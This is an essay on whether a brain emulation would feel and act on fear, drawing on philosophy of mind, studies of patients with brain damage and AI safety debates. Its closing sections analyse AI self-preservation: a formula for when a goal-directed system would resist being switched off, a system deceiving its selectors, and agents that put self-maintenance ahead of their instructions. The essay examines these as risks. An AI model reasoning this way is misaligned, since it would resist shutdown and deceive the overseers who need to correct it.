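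Continuous quantities are not a serious obstacle to copying behaviour. A 16-bit number can divide a range of 100 millivolts into 65,536 steps of about 0.0015 millivolts, and programmers can use more bits if the rounding error is still larger than the brain's own noise.

The inseparability of scales is more of a problem, because whole brain emulation depends on scale separation. Seth describes measures that could help test whether the brain's scales are separable. Researchers could predict a brain region's future activity from its current average activity, then check whether adding data from single cells improves the prediction. If it doesn't, the modeller could probably leave out the single-cell data for that purpose. If it does, the model would need more detail, and researchers could repeat the test at a finer level.

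Even a model that passed such a test might not satisfy Milinkovic and Aru, because their theory is about consciousness and not only behaviour. According to SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness*, they want researchers to look for the right kind of physical system instead of the right program. Neuromorphic hardware might qualify if it had the right interactions between scales and the right limits on energy. Austin Burgess notes in The Debrief that Milinkovic and Aru do not claim the system must be carbon-based and have not tested their theory experimentally.

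An experiment on threat responses would be more useful for copying fear. Researchers could record the spikes in an animal's threat circuits and use them to predict when it would freeze or flee. They could then add measurements of neuromodulators, glial activity and the cells' energy supply, one at a time, to see which improved the predictions.

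## The argument that function is enough

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a silicon copy of a brain would feel whatever the original felt, provided that its parts did the same jobs. His argument is about consciousness, but it starts with the claim that such a copy would behave as the original did, which is much easier to accept. Only this first claim is needed to consider whether a copy would run from a dog.

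### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips. The first chip replaces a single neuron. It converts incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, works out what the neuron would have done, and converts the result back. A second chip then replaces a neighboring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need no chemistry between them. The replacement continues until no neurons are left. If glia matter, chips replace them too.

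Throughout, the system keeps what Chalmers calls its functional organisation. This consists of a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. For part number i, the rule is

x_i(t+1) = f_i(x₁(t), x₂(t), …, x_N(t), I(t))

where x₁ to x_N are the states of the N parts and I is the input from outside. Suppose a chip follows the same rule f_i as the neuron it replaced and starts in the matching state. After one step, every part of the system is in the state it would have been in anyway. The same is then true after two steps, and so on for as long as the inputs match. The muscles receive the same signals, so behaviour can't change. (If neurons are partly random, the chip has to match their probabilities.)

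Suppose a dog runs at someone whose brain is half silicon. The chips in her threat circuits respond to the sight as her neurons used to, so adrenaline still speeds up her heart, and other chips respond to the faster heartbeat. She runs, as she would have before. The next day she crosses the road to avoid the dog, because the inner states that made her want to avoid it still have the same effects. Her threat response and her motive both survive because we have assumed that the chips do what the neurons did.

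### Could the feeling fade?

Chalmers then supposes, for the sake of argument, that a brain made entirely of chips would feel nothing. Experience would then have to disappear as chips replaced the neurons. It could vanish all at once when one particular neuron was replaced, but he finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. The other possibility is that it would fade gradually as more neurons were replaced.

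Chalmers calls the person at the halfway stage Joe. At a basketball game, Joe says and believes that the players' uniforms look bright red to him, but he experiences a pale pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. If the dog ran at him, he would shout that he was terrified while feeling perhaps a faint unease. His reasoning is sound, but he is wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers considers this so unlikely that he concludes the feeling would not fade and the all-silicon brain would be conscious.

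John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, suggested that the patient might notice. As chips replaced more neurons, the patient would want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this horrified thought, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they always did, and Searle would hardly want to attribute the thought to the chips.

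A more troublesome objection is that people's reports about their feelings may be reliable only in ordinary brains. The two sides disagree partly about whether those reports stay reliable after chips have replaced half the neurons. Fear also makes the argument harder to apply. Chalmers claims only that rational people can judge their experiences well when they are not distracted, and someone facing a charging dog is very distracted. His argument works better for someone lying awake the night before an operation, who has hours to notice how she feels.

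His second argument is meant to be stronger. He imagines a surgeon installing a silicon copy of one small circuit next to the original, with a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. If the material affected experience, flipping the switch could make an apple look red, then blue, then red again. The person would notice nothing, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals either way. If the circuit contributed to dread, the dread could come and go several times a minute while the person sincerely said it had been constant.

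Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, thinks introspection could miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain received exactly the same signals from the back. But Chalmers had already pointed out an awkward consequence of this view. The molecules in a living brain change constantly without affecting what its circuits do. If changes of material could alter experience unnoticed, our own experiences might be changing all the time without our knowing.

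That seems to favour Chalmers, though not decisively, and he presents his case as a plausibility argument rather than a proof. He thinks that in our universe, as a matter of natural law, the right organisation always comes with the right experience. He does not go as far as saying that fear is nothing more than its causal role.

Unlike the conclusion about behaviour, the conclusion about experience therefore needs a premise about how well people know their own feelings. If Schwitzgebel is right, the copy might feel nothing even though it would still run from the dog.

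### Whether the parts could exist

Both conclusions assume that something other than a neuron can do what a neuron does. Chalmers does not have to show that silicon can, because if it can't, he says, no silicon system would have the same organisation as a brain, and his principle would not apply to silicon. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar materials to support the organisation that consciousness requires. So even if function is all that matters, only brains might have the required function, and an emulation would then lack it. Cao's view of the brain's chemistry is close to this.

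The neuron's function may also be hard to discover. In 2015, Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported that an unfamiliar taste starts chemical changes in neurons of the insula that last for three to eight hours. These changes could explain how people and animals come to dislike a food that made them sick long after they ate it. An engineer who tested such a neuron for a few seconds at a time would see its responses vary for no apparent reason, and might design a chip that could never learn the aversion.

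Small random faults in the chips are probably harmless, but errors that all the chips share are not. Suppose 10,000 neurons jointly signal danger, and each chip's firing rate is wrong by about 5%. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the group's average is off by only about 5%/√10,000 = 0.05%. But if every chip omits the effect of the same hormone, and therefore fires 5% too slowly, the average is also 5% too slow. Leaving out neuromodulators or hormones would cause this kind of shared error.

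Chalmers judges whether two systems are the same at any level of detail fine enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. He guesses that the level of whole neurons is fine enough, and that a coarser level might be too. Dividing a brain only into left and right hemispheres would be too coarse, because a match at that level would tell us almost nothing about what the person would do. The definition is reasonable, but nobody can say in advance which level qualifies. The crab's stomach circuit suggests that a copy need not match every cell, but also that two versions can behave alike until something unusual happens.

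Mitelut would allow a much coarser match. He conjectures that behaviour and conscious states depend on the pattern of activity in the brain, not on how that activity was produced. He sees no reason in principle why a model trained on enough coarse fMRI data should not succeed. Chalmers's argument would support such a model only if activity at that resolution determined everything the person might do. The evidence on neuromodulators makes this doubtful, since these chemicals can change how a circuit will respond to the next event without yet changing the circuit's activity.

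### Where the system ends

In Chalmers's story, the chips stay connected to a living body, which keeps sending signals and carrying out the brain's commands. The story is therefore not direct evidence about a brain model without a body. Even with perfect chips, the person could become less cautious if the inputs changed.

Suppose a frightening situation normally raises the heart rate enough to make kH equal 0.5 in the formula for the mouse hearts, caution = R × (1 + kH). Caution is then 1.5R. If the programmers instead hold the heart's signal at its resting value, caution falls by a third, to R, although they have changed nothing in the brain.

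One remedy is to draw the boundary around the whole body and replace the organs by the same method. An artificial heart would have to speed up in response to adrenaline, and artificial sensors in the arteries would have to signal the change to the brain. Parts of the body that affect neither the brain nor what the person can do could be left out. Another remedy is to keep the boundary at the skull and supply the right inputs from a simulated body. Either way, the claim that function is enough does not support leaving out the body's functions.

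### Simulated storms

Most proposed emulations are programs, which raise a worry that doesn't apply to a brain made of chips. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, observed that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to drench them or a simulated fire to burn down the neighbourhood. He saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, and on this view a simulation of fear wouldn't be afraid either.

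But simulating some processes does reproduce them. A program that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 gets 42, which is a real answer to the sum. Searle accepts that his adding machine can calculate, although he denies that it understands numbers. He also anticipates the reply that minds and computers both process information, whereas storms don't. He answers that if processing information involves understanding, computers don't do it. If it doesn't, thermostats and stomachs do it too, so it can't be what makes something a mind.

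Fear seems to be partly like a calculation, which a simulation can actually perform, and partly like a storm, which it can only represent. If a simulated brain controls a robot and decides to run from a dog, the robot really does get away. Simulated adrenaline can't speed up a living heart, but it can speed up a simulated one, and the simulated brain only needs the signals that come back. The comparison with a storm is therefore no objection to copying behaviour or the motives behind it. It doesn't settle whether the simulation would actually feel fear or only represent the feeling.

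Searle argues that copying a brain's pattern of firing isn't enough to produce understanding. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese operating a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man receives a question in Chinese, looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close, and the correct Chinese answer comes out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and concludes that a machine would need the brain's "causal powers" to understand. He leaves open whether anything other than living tissue could have them, and compares this to the question of whether anything besides chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

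The common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one component, and the understanding belongs to the whole system. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This sounds right for a small rulebook, but no one could memorise the workings of 86 billion neurons, so it is hard to know how far to trust our intuition about that case.

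Chalmers extends his replacement story to cover such cases. Tiny people replace the neurons one by one, then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records, until one person does all the work. If no step changes the organisation, he argues, the system's experience survives, although the worker doesn't share it. The argument needs something like this extra step to cover a brain emulation on an ordinary computer, where a limited number of processors take turns updating numbers in memory. Someone could accept that a brain made of separate chips would feel fear and still doubt that a program would.

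### A brain made of people

To challenge functionalism, Ned Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, imagined giving each of a billion people in China a two-way radio and having them run an artificial body for an hour. Satellites display a letter showing the state of the whole system. Each person follows one simple rule, such as sending a certain signal and changing the letter from G to M when a certain input arrives. Together, the rules describe how somebody's mind gets from inputs and states to outputs and new states. Block thought there was good reason to doubt that anything would feel afraid if the body screamed at the sight of a dog, and so good reason to doubt functionalism.

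One functionalist answer is that a billion people would be far too few, and that our intuitions about a large enough crowd are worthless because we can't imagine it. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated that a mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. The number is so large because Block's rules refer to the state of the entire system, and even 100 million on–off switches have 2^100,000,000 combined states, or about 10^30,000,000.

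But if each of the billion people looked after 86 neurons instead, they could cover a whole brain, though they would be slow. If each person could update one neuron per second, which is very optimistic, simulating a millisecond of brain activity would take 86 seconds and simulating an hour would take nearly ten years. Block didn't think slowness mattered. He said we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only in time-lapse films, and we wouldn't deny that they had minds. Chalmers admits that his switch argument can't directly rule out that speed matters, because a much slower circuit wouldn't work in a normal brain, but he sees no reason to think it does.

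Another answer is that it is just as strange that a brain has feelings. Nobody who looked at a lump of grey tissue would guess that it could be terrified. Block replies that we have overwhelming evidence about brains, because we have both brains and feelings, but no such evidence about crowds. That is fair, and if both sides have only intuition, the argument ends in a near stalemate. Chalmers's replacement story at least gives a reason to extend what we know about brains to other systems with the same organisation.

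### Same behaviour or same workings

So far, "the same function" has meant the same inner organisation. People also use the phrase for something that only behaves the same from the outside. The drinks machine in Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* shows the difference. It sells a Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
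| Someone inserts a nickel | Nothing comes out; go to state 2 | A Coke comes out; go to state 1 |
| Someone inserts a dime | A Coke comes out; stay in state 1 | A Coke and a nickel come out; go to state 1 |

State 2 is whatever state the machine is in after it has been paid five cents. It could be the position of a lever or a charge in a circuit. A second machine might keep a list of every coin it has received and look up the right response to the whole list. Customers couldn't tell the machines apart, but the second has no state that does the job of state 2.

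Block says that functionalism requires the right inner states as well as the right behaviour. The view that overall behaviour is enough is closer to behaviourism, the older theory that wanting or fearing something is just being disposed to act in certain ways. He later applied the idea of the second machine to conversation, imagining a device, known as Blockhead, that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone might say. Nobody could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ possible strings of only 20 words. The lecture notes *Four Challenges to Functionalism* list Blockhead alongside the China brain and discuss whether each case contradicts functionalism or only some kinds of it. Blockhead is a problem only for the view that behaviour is enough.

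A language model can respond sensibly to sentences that nobody has written before, so it is not a lookup table. But like a lookup table, it could pass a test of behaviour and fail a test of organisation. Asked about walking home past a loose dog, it may give the same cautious answer as a person who was once bitten. In the person, the caution depends on threat circuits that change the heartbeat, respond to the change, and compete with hunger or the wish to get home. Training rewards the model only for its words, not for any of those steps. The model might still have inner states that play part of the role of fear, but researchers would have to look inside it to find out, because the text alone can't show this.

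Block also pointed out that the best explanation of the China brain's screams is that somebody designed it to imitate us. This explanation also fits a language model well, because it learns from people's descriptions of fear. An emulation screams because it has copies of the circuits that made the original person scream, not because somebody programmed the scream. The scream is therefore good evidence that the copied circuits work, but not that the emulation feels anything, because an accurate copy would scream either way.

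Anyone who requires the right organisation must also decide how much of it to require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that injury tends to cause and that produces anxiety, wincing and a desire for it to stop. Block objects that an easily built machine could meet a definition of this sort. A machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch", connected through two suitable inner states, would count as being in pain. He calls definitions that include too much "liberal" and those that exclude too much "chauvinist". A definition of fear based on common knowledge might include a sophisticated burglar alarm, while one based on the neuroscience of the amygdala might exclude S.M., who panicked without a working amygdala. Block thinks no version of functionalism avoids both faults. A definition could allow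 for several kinds of fear, but somebody would still have to decide which details of human fear were essential.

### An emulation that acts afraid

Suppose a scanned emulation in a virtual body backs away from a dog, its simulated heart racing, and begs the programmers to stop the test. The main views disagree about what is happening.

| View | The emulation | A language model that writes the same plea |
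|---|---|---|
| The right overall behaviour is enough | Feels fear | Feels fear, if the rest of its behaviour also matches |
| The right organisation is enough | Feels fear, if the model is detailed enough | Probably doesn't feel human-like fear |
| A program is never enough by itself (Searle) | Its program gives no reason to think it feels fear | The same |

Seth would also doubt that either of them felt anything, because neither is alive. On the second view, the emulation would need more than fearful behavior. LeDoux's evidence shows that people can have a threat response without consciously feeling fear, so the emulation would also need whatever produces the feeling. A model with an accurate amygdala but a crude cortex might flee convincingly while feeling little fear.

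Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, says that an emulation without consciousness would presumably have no ethical weight, and that a working emulation need not be conscious unless functionalism about consciousness is true. If so, whether its fear matters morally, and whether the programmers have a duty to stop, depends on a dispute that no test of behaviour can resolve. But Kent also mentions people who think that how a being processes information is what ultimately matters, and some philosophers hold that frustrating a being's desires can wrong it even if it feels nothing. On those views, the plea may deserve attention whether or not the emulation has feelings.

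Copying makes the question more pressing. Kent asks whether running the same life N times is N times as valuable as running it once, or whether the repeats add nothing. The same uncertainty applies to harm. Suppose the programmers make 1,000 identical runs of a frightening test, and there is a 10% chance that the emulation feels it. The expected harm is that of 100 real frights if every run counts, but a tenth of one fright if identical runs count only once.

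If Chalmers is right, programmers who wanted to spare the emulation its fear could not remove the feeling and keep the organisation that produces it. They would have to change how the emulation worked, and quite possibly what it did the next time it met a dog. On Searle's view, there may be no feeling to remove.

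## Whether a mind without bodily fear would be reckless

Programmers who built an emulation without fear might also leave it without caution. Nobody has tried this, because no human emulation exists. But researchers have studied how people gamble after brain damage has weakened their emotional reactions, and how the few people born unable to feel pain get hurt.

### Gut feelings and four decks of cards

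The neurologist Antonio Damasio developed the somatic-marker hypothesis to explain why a group of patients made poor decisions even though their intelligence was largely intact. They had weak emotional reactions and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain. Damasio proposed that healthy people learn to link possible outcomes with bodily reactions, which he called somatic markers. An investor who once lost her savings might feel her stomach tighten when someone offers her a similar deal, and the feeling would steer her away from it.

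Damasio also proposed an "as-if loop", in which the brain represents a bodily reaction without producing one in the body. A scan of an adult brain might capture this loop, so a copy without a body could still have something like gut feelings.

Damasio's group tested the hypothesis with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over cards from four decks. They win money on every card but also lose money on some.

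| Decks | Win on each card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

The players don't know these totals, or that the game ends after 100 cards.

In an experiment published in 1997, the group also measured how much the players sweated, a sign of bodily arousal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, report that healthy players began to sweat before risky choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they had adequate conscious knowledge of the game. Patients with ventromedial damage did not sweat in anticipation and played badly. Several worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them. If Damasio's explanation is right, a copy without bodily signals might know that something was dangerous and do it anyway.

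### Whether the players needed a gut feeling

The experimenters had asked open questions, such as what the players knew about the game and how they felt about it. People often leave things out when they answer such questions. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. From the first set of questions, asked after 20 cards, most students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. They reported a good strategy more reliably than they followed it, so their choices could be explained without an unconscious signal.

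Unlike Maia and McClelland, Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured sweating in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*. They found that players improved after they gained knowledge of the decks, not after their bodies began to react differently to good and bad choices.

Bachara and colleagues reply that their hypothesis is about whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player's knowledge is conscious. They think better evidence comes from the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. This is a fair reply to a study that tested only healthy students, but the patients' behaviour may have another explanation. The first few cards make the bad decks look better, so players form a preference that they then have to abandon. Maia and McClelland (2005) describe an experiment in which Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove this early advantage. Patients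 with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. If they had needed gut feelings to play well, they should still have struggled.

Another analysis, which Bechara and colleagues cite, found that such patients base their choices on the most recent outcome instead of the whole record. Suppose a bad deck's entire $1,250 loss falls on one card in ten. A player who considers only the last card will see a $100 win nine times out of ten and prefer this deck to one that pays $50, although the bad deck loses an average of $25 per card. The player would look fearless because they gave too little weight to older losses.

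The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls considers it noisy and inefficient for the brain to send a signal to the body and then read it back, when the prefrontal cortex has direct connections to areas that select actions. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further and rejects any important role for bodily responses in producing emotion. That seems too strong, because a racing heart made mice more cautious. But the gambling task doesn't show that people normally need such signals to decide well, and Maia and McClelland are right that the results neither disprove the hypothesis nor require it.

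### When less fear pays

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) used a series of coin tosses to test whether weaker emotions could be an advantage. In the card game, players can learn about the deck from a loss, but each coin toss is independent of the last, so a player gains nothing by backing off after losing.

Each player had $20 and 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or stake it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar, and tails paid $2.50. The average return on a stake was therefore

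0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25

which is 25 cents more than keeping the dollar. Someone who invested every time would expect to finish with $25 and had only a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

| Group | Rounds in which they invested | Rounds after a loss in which they invested | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | $25.70 |
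| 19 healthy players | 57.6% | 40.5% | $22.80 |
| 7 patients with brain damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | $20.07 |

How often the groups invested is more informative than how much they earned, because earnings depended partly on luck. Each investment gained an average of 25 cents. Investing in 83.7% of the 20 rounds should produce about $24.19, and investing in 57.6% about $22.88. Better decisions therefore explain roughly $1.30 of the $2.90 gap between the first two groups, and lucky tosses probably explain the rest.

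All 15 patients had done poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game. Their weak response to losses may have hurt them there, but it helped them in the coin toss game. If tails had paid $1.50 instead of $2.50, each investment would have lost an average of 25 cents, and investing at the same rate would have cost them about $4.19. Nobody knows whether they would have kept investing at that payoff. Shiv and colleagues also note that players knew the odds of the coin toss but not those of the cards, and that the brain may handle known and unknown odds differently.

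In one reported case, a patient with ventromedial prefrontal damage was driving on an icy road. Other drivers panicked, braked and skidded. The patient remembered that he shouldn't brake, steered gently out of a skid and drove on. His calm helped because he already knew how to drive on ice.

### Two people who did not mind losing

People usually dislike losing a sum more than they like winning it, which economists call loss aversion. A simple way to express the value of a gamble with even odds is

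value = ½G − ½λL

where G is the possible gain, L is the possible loss and λ is the extra weight that the person gives to losses. At λ = 2, a chance to win $20 or lose $15 is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the person refuses. At λ = 1, it is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the person accepts.

Most people reject this gamble, according to Caltech. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), De Martino and colleagues offered gambles to two people with damage to both amygdalae. The two accepted risky gambles much more often than similar people without the damage, as if they weighed losses and gains about equally (λ close to 1). But they still responded normally to changes in the odds and the stakes. Someone with λ = 1 would turn down an even chance of winning $10 or losing $15, because its expected value is −$2.50. Loss aversion is only one part of caution, and people without it can still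 avoid bad bets.

Other studies suggest that amygdala damage makes people bolder, but that they still respond to some of the things that usually affect decisions. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two patients who gambled more than usual. Like most people's, the patients' choices still depended on whether the experimenters described the options as gains or losses.

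The twins in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* played a computer game in which they collected tokens near a sleeping predator. They went closer to the predator than healthy players did, although they tended to rate the most dangerous predator as particularly likely to wake. The two groups kept similar numbers of tokens in the end, so the twins' boldness didn't hurt their results much.

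With so few patients, it is hard to be sure which part of the brain matters. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* reports that damage to the hippocampus, but not to the amygdala, changed people's decisions about approaching a threat. A modeller who reproduced only the amygdala accurately might still produce a copy that was too bold.

### Life without pain

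Pain protects the body more directly than a dislike of losing money does. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six people from northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. All had bitten and injured their lips or tongue in early childhood, and most had suffered broken bones or bone infections that their families noticed only because of a limp or an unused limb. The cause was a fault in a single type of ion channel that pain-sensing nerves need, which even a perfect map of those nerves would not have shown.

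The researchers also heard about a boy who pushed knives through his arms and walked on burning coals to entertain people in the street. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof while playing with friends.

The boy's story is the best support here for the idea that a mind without bodily discomfort would be reckless. The other injuries don't involve knowingly accepting harm for a goal. A toddler who bites through her tongue, for example, doesn't know that she is harming herself. She feels no pain that would warn her or give her a reason to stop.

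A warning without pain may not be enough to prevent injury. The surgeon Paul Brand treated people with leprosy whose damaged nerves no longer carried pain signals. His team built sensors that warned them with sounds or lights when they pressed too hard on something, but the patients often ignored the warnings. When the team tried electric shocks instead, some patients understood the signal but switched the system off when they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. Brand concluded that the signal had to hurt and that the patient must not be able to turn it off.

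A copy in an indestructible virtual body would not need pain to avoid damage. A copy controlling a robot would need a way to detect damage and a reason to avoid it. Neither would have to reproduce human pain exactly, but Brand's experience suggests that a warning light would not be enough.

### The body as a safety system

Damasio also co-wrote the 2025 paper by Kadambi and colleagues, which applies a similar idea to AI. They report that later models recognised the human figure made of dots better than earlier ones did, and they expect more training and better designs to reduce such problems further. If they are right, models without bodies can overcome at least part of a weakness that they connect with having no body.

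The paper conjectures that modelling internal states "may reduce the risk" of behaviour that is harmfully indifferent to others. Iacoboni is more definite in the UCLA Health press release, calling the lack of internal regulation "a safety limitation". The research does not yet compare otherwise similar AI systems with and without internal regulation in a situation where recklessness would cause harm.

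Kadambi and colleagues propose tests that would come closer to this. In one, an AI agent's energy and temperature would change, and it would have to rest or look for food even when this conflicted with its task. A high score would show that the agent took care of itself, but also that it put its own stability ahead of its instructions, which might make it harder to control. A second test would place agents in situations where one agent's internal state affected another's, and would measure whether they helped each other. Helping each other is closer to what people want from a safe system, although an agent might help only the partner whose state affected its own.

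In 2023, the psychologist Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues compared AI that recognises emotions but shares none of them to a sociopath, and proposed giving machines artificial vulnerability. They reasoned that a machine that could itself suffer harm might have some basis for caring about harm to others.

But antisocial people also get hungry, feel pain and can die, and some still hurt others without remorse, so a vulnerable body is not enough to prevent this. Weak fear may be part of the explanation. In 1957, the psychologist David Lykken found that a group of sociopathic people were poor at learning to avoid choices that brought electric shocks. But S.M. is far less fearful than most people and has mostly been a victim of violence rather than a cause of it.

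People don't seem to need to have felt pain to recognise it in others, either. Also in 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people born without a normal sense of pain. They judged pain from other people's faces about as well as healthy volunteers did, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without seeing or hearing the person's reaction. Recognising pain isn't the same as caring about it, but the result suggests that people can learn about others' suffering in more than one way. An emulation of a kind person might keep much of that learning even if it could no longer feel bodily pain.

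### Whether an unfeeling mind would do anything

In Edge's *Caring Machines*, the psychologist Abigail Marsh concludes nearly the opposite, that a machine without feelings would be harmless because it would do nothing. She describes Elliott, a patient of Damasio's whose ventromedial cortex was severely damaged after surgery for a brain tumour. He was still intelligent but struggled to decide what to have for lunch or which pen to use. Marsh argues that choosing requires wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is an emotion. She compares an unfeeling machine to a severely depressed person who stays in bed because nothing seems likely to bring pleasure.

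Elliott's case is hard to reconcile with the gambling experiments if losing emotion always has the same effect. In the card game, patients with ventromedial damage chose one card after another. In Shiv's coin game, eight patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial area, invested in 79% of rounds. The difference may arise because an experimenter gives the players two or four options and waits for an answer, whereas nobody organizes daily life this way. A copy with the same fault might take risks when asked to choose but do little when left alone.

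Marsh is probably right that a mind needs something that makes some outcomes matter more than others. In 1995, Zhou and Palmiter reported that mice bred without the ability to make dopamine became inactive, stopped eating and starved unless they received a drug that replaced it. An emulation that left out dopamine might therefore be inert instead of reckless.

It is much less clear that the mind has to *feel* the difference. A chess program scores each position and picks the move with the best score. Most people would say that it has no feelings, yet it can always choose between two openings. Marsh's argument shows that a system without preferences would be harmless, but that is limited reassurance because people build AI systems to pursue goals.

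She adds that a machine with feelings would still need to care about others, or it would be more like a shark than a dolphin. She and Christov-Moore largely agree on this.

### No survival instinct

Another reason for optimism is that AI did not evolve. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence helped our ancestors survive and gain status. In AI, intelligence and survival are separate, so intelligence can serve whatever goal its makers choose. Even in animals, they say, the desire to dominate seems more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. Orangutans are clever and mostly live alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy.

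This argument would not apply to a scanned human brain, because its hypothalamus and brainstem would be copies of evolved circuits. Unless the programmers removed those circuits, the simulated brain would have the usual human drives.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks AI will undergo natural selection because companies keep and copy the systems that succeed, and he expects this competition to favour selfish systems. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have produced meek and obedient animals by choosing which dogs reproduce, and AI companies can likewise choose which systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich admit this does not guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous.

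Selection could affect emulations as well. Suppose a company starts with equal numbers of copies of a cautious worker and a bold one, and the bold worker's copies increase by 10% a month because they finish dangerous jobs sooner. After two years there would be nearly ten bold copies for every cautious one (1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8), even though no individual had become bolder.

### Survival as a means to an end

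The best-known objection to LeCun and Zador is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, whether or not it evolved, because it usually can't achieve the goal after somebody switches it off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Geoffrey Hinton made it too in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), saying that a capable system would work out for itself that it needed to survive.

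Suppose that achieving the goal is worth G to the system, that it will succeed with probability p if it keeps running, and that someone will switch it off first with probability q if it does nothing. Let c be the cost of preventing this, including the cost to anything else the system values. Resisting is worthwhile if

q × p × G > c

With q = 0.1, p = 0.8 and G = 100, the system gains 8 by resisting, so it will resist if c is less than 8, even though no term in the calculation represents fear.

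Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in the same article that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering resources and making sure nobody can stop them. The formula shows why. If the coffee is worth 1 instead of 100, the gain from resisting is only 0.08, and almost any concern for other people outweighs it. But if fetching coffee is the only thing a system values, c includes only how much resisting would interfere with getting it. A system with a single narrow goal can therefore be more dangerous than one with an important goal that competes with others.

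The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo rejects the idea that caring about survival could begin as a means to another goal. He thinks such caring requires a body that has to keep maintaining itself and could fail. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it doesn't. It might ask whether a job could wait until tomorrow, and it would probably refuse to go to Mars. This is a plausible account of what it takes to care about existing, but a system can take steps to keep itself running without caring in this sense.

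Omohundro's argument makes AI's lack of a survival instinct less reassuring, because it starts from LeCun and Zador's own point that AI can serve any goal. It does not show that present AI systems protect themselves, which is a question for experiments. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave Omohundro's argument out of their paper. They consider a system that hides its selfishness from the people selecting it, and answer that it would have to be selfish already. If Omohundro is right, having a goal that those people would otherwise change might be enough to make a system deceive them.

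It also creates a problem for Marsh, since a chess-like system that felt nothing could still have a reason to stay switched on. The result is mixed for Kadambi and Christov-Moore, because a system without a body might take care of itself after all without being careful with others. In the formula, harm to other people matters only if the system counts it in c. Giving the system a body that can suffer would give it more reason to protect itself, but would not necessarily add anything to c.

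### A person with backups

A faithful human emulation would have both kinds of reason to stay alive, because it would inherit the original's fear of death and still have plans to complete. But its operators could save a copy of its state every night and restart it from the latest copy after a disaster.

Someone with 40 years left to live who takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of death loses about 15 days of life on average. If an emulation is backed up nightly and loses only the time since its last backup, which averages 12 hours, the expected loss from the same risk is 0.001 × 12 hours, or about 43 seconds. On this calculation, the emulation could sensibly take many risks that would be foolish for the original person.

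Whether the emulation would accept the calculation depends on what it thinks survival is. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that being survived by an exact replica is about as good as ordinary survival. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies for particular tasks and to see a copy's end as more like forgetting than dying. An emulation that thought of its backup as someone else would fear death as much as anyone does.

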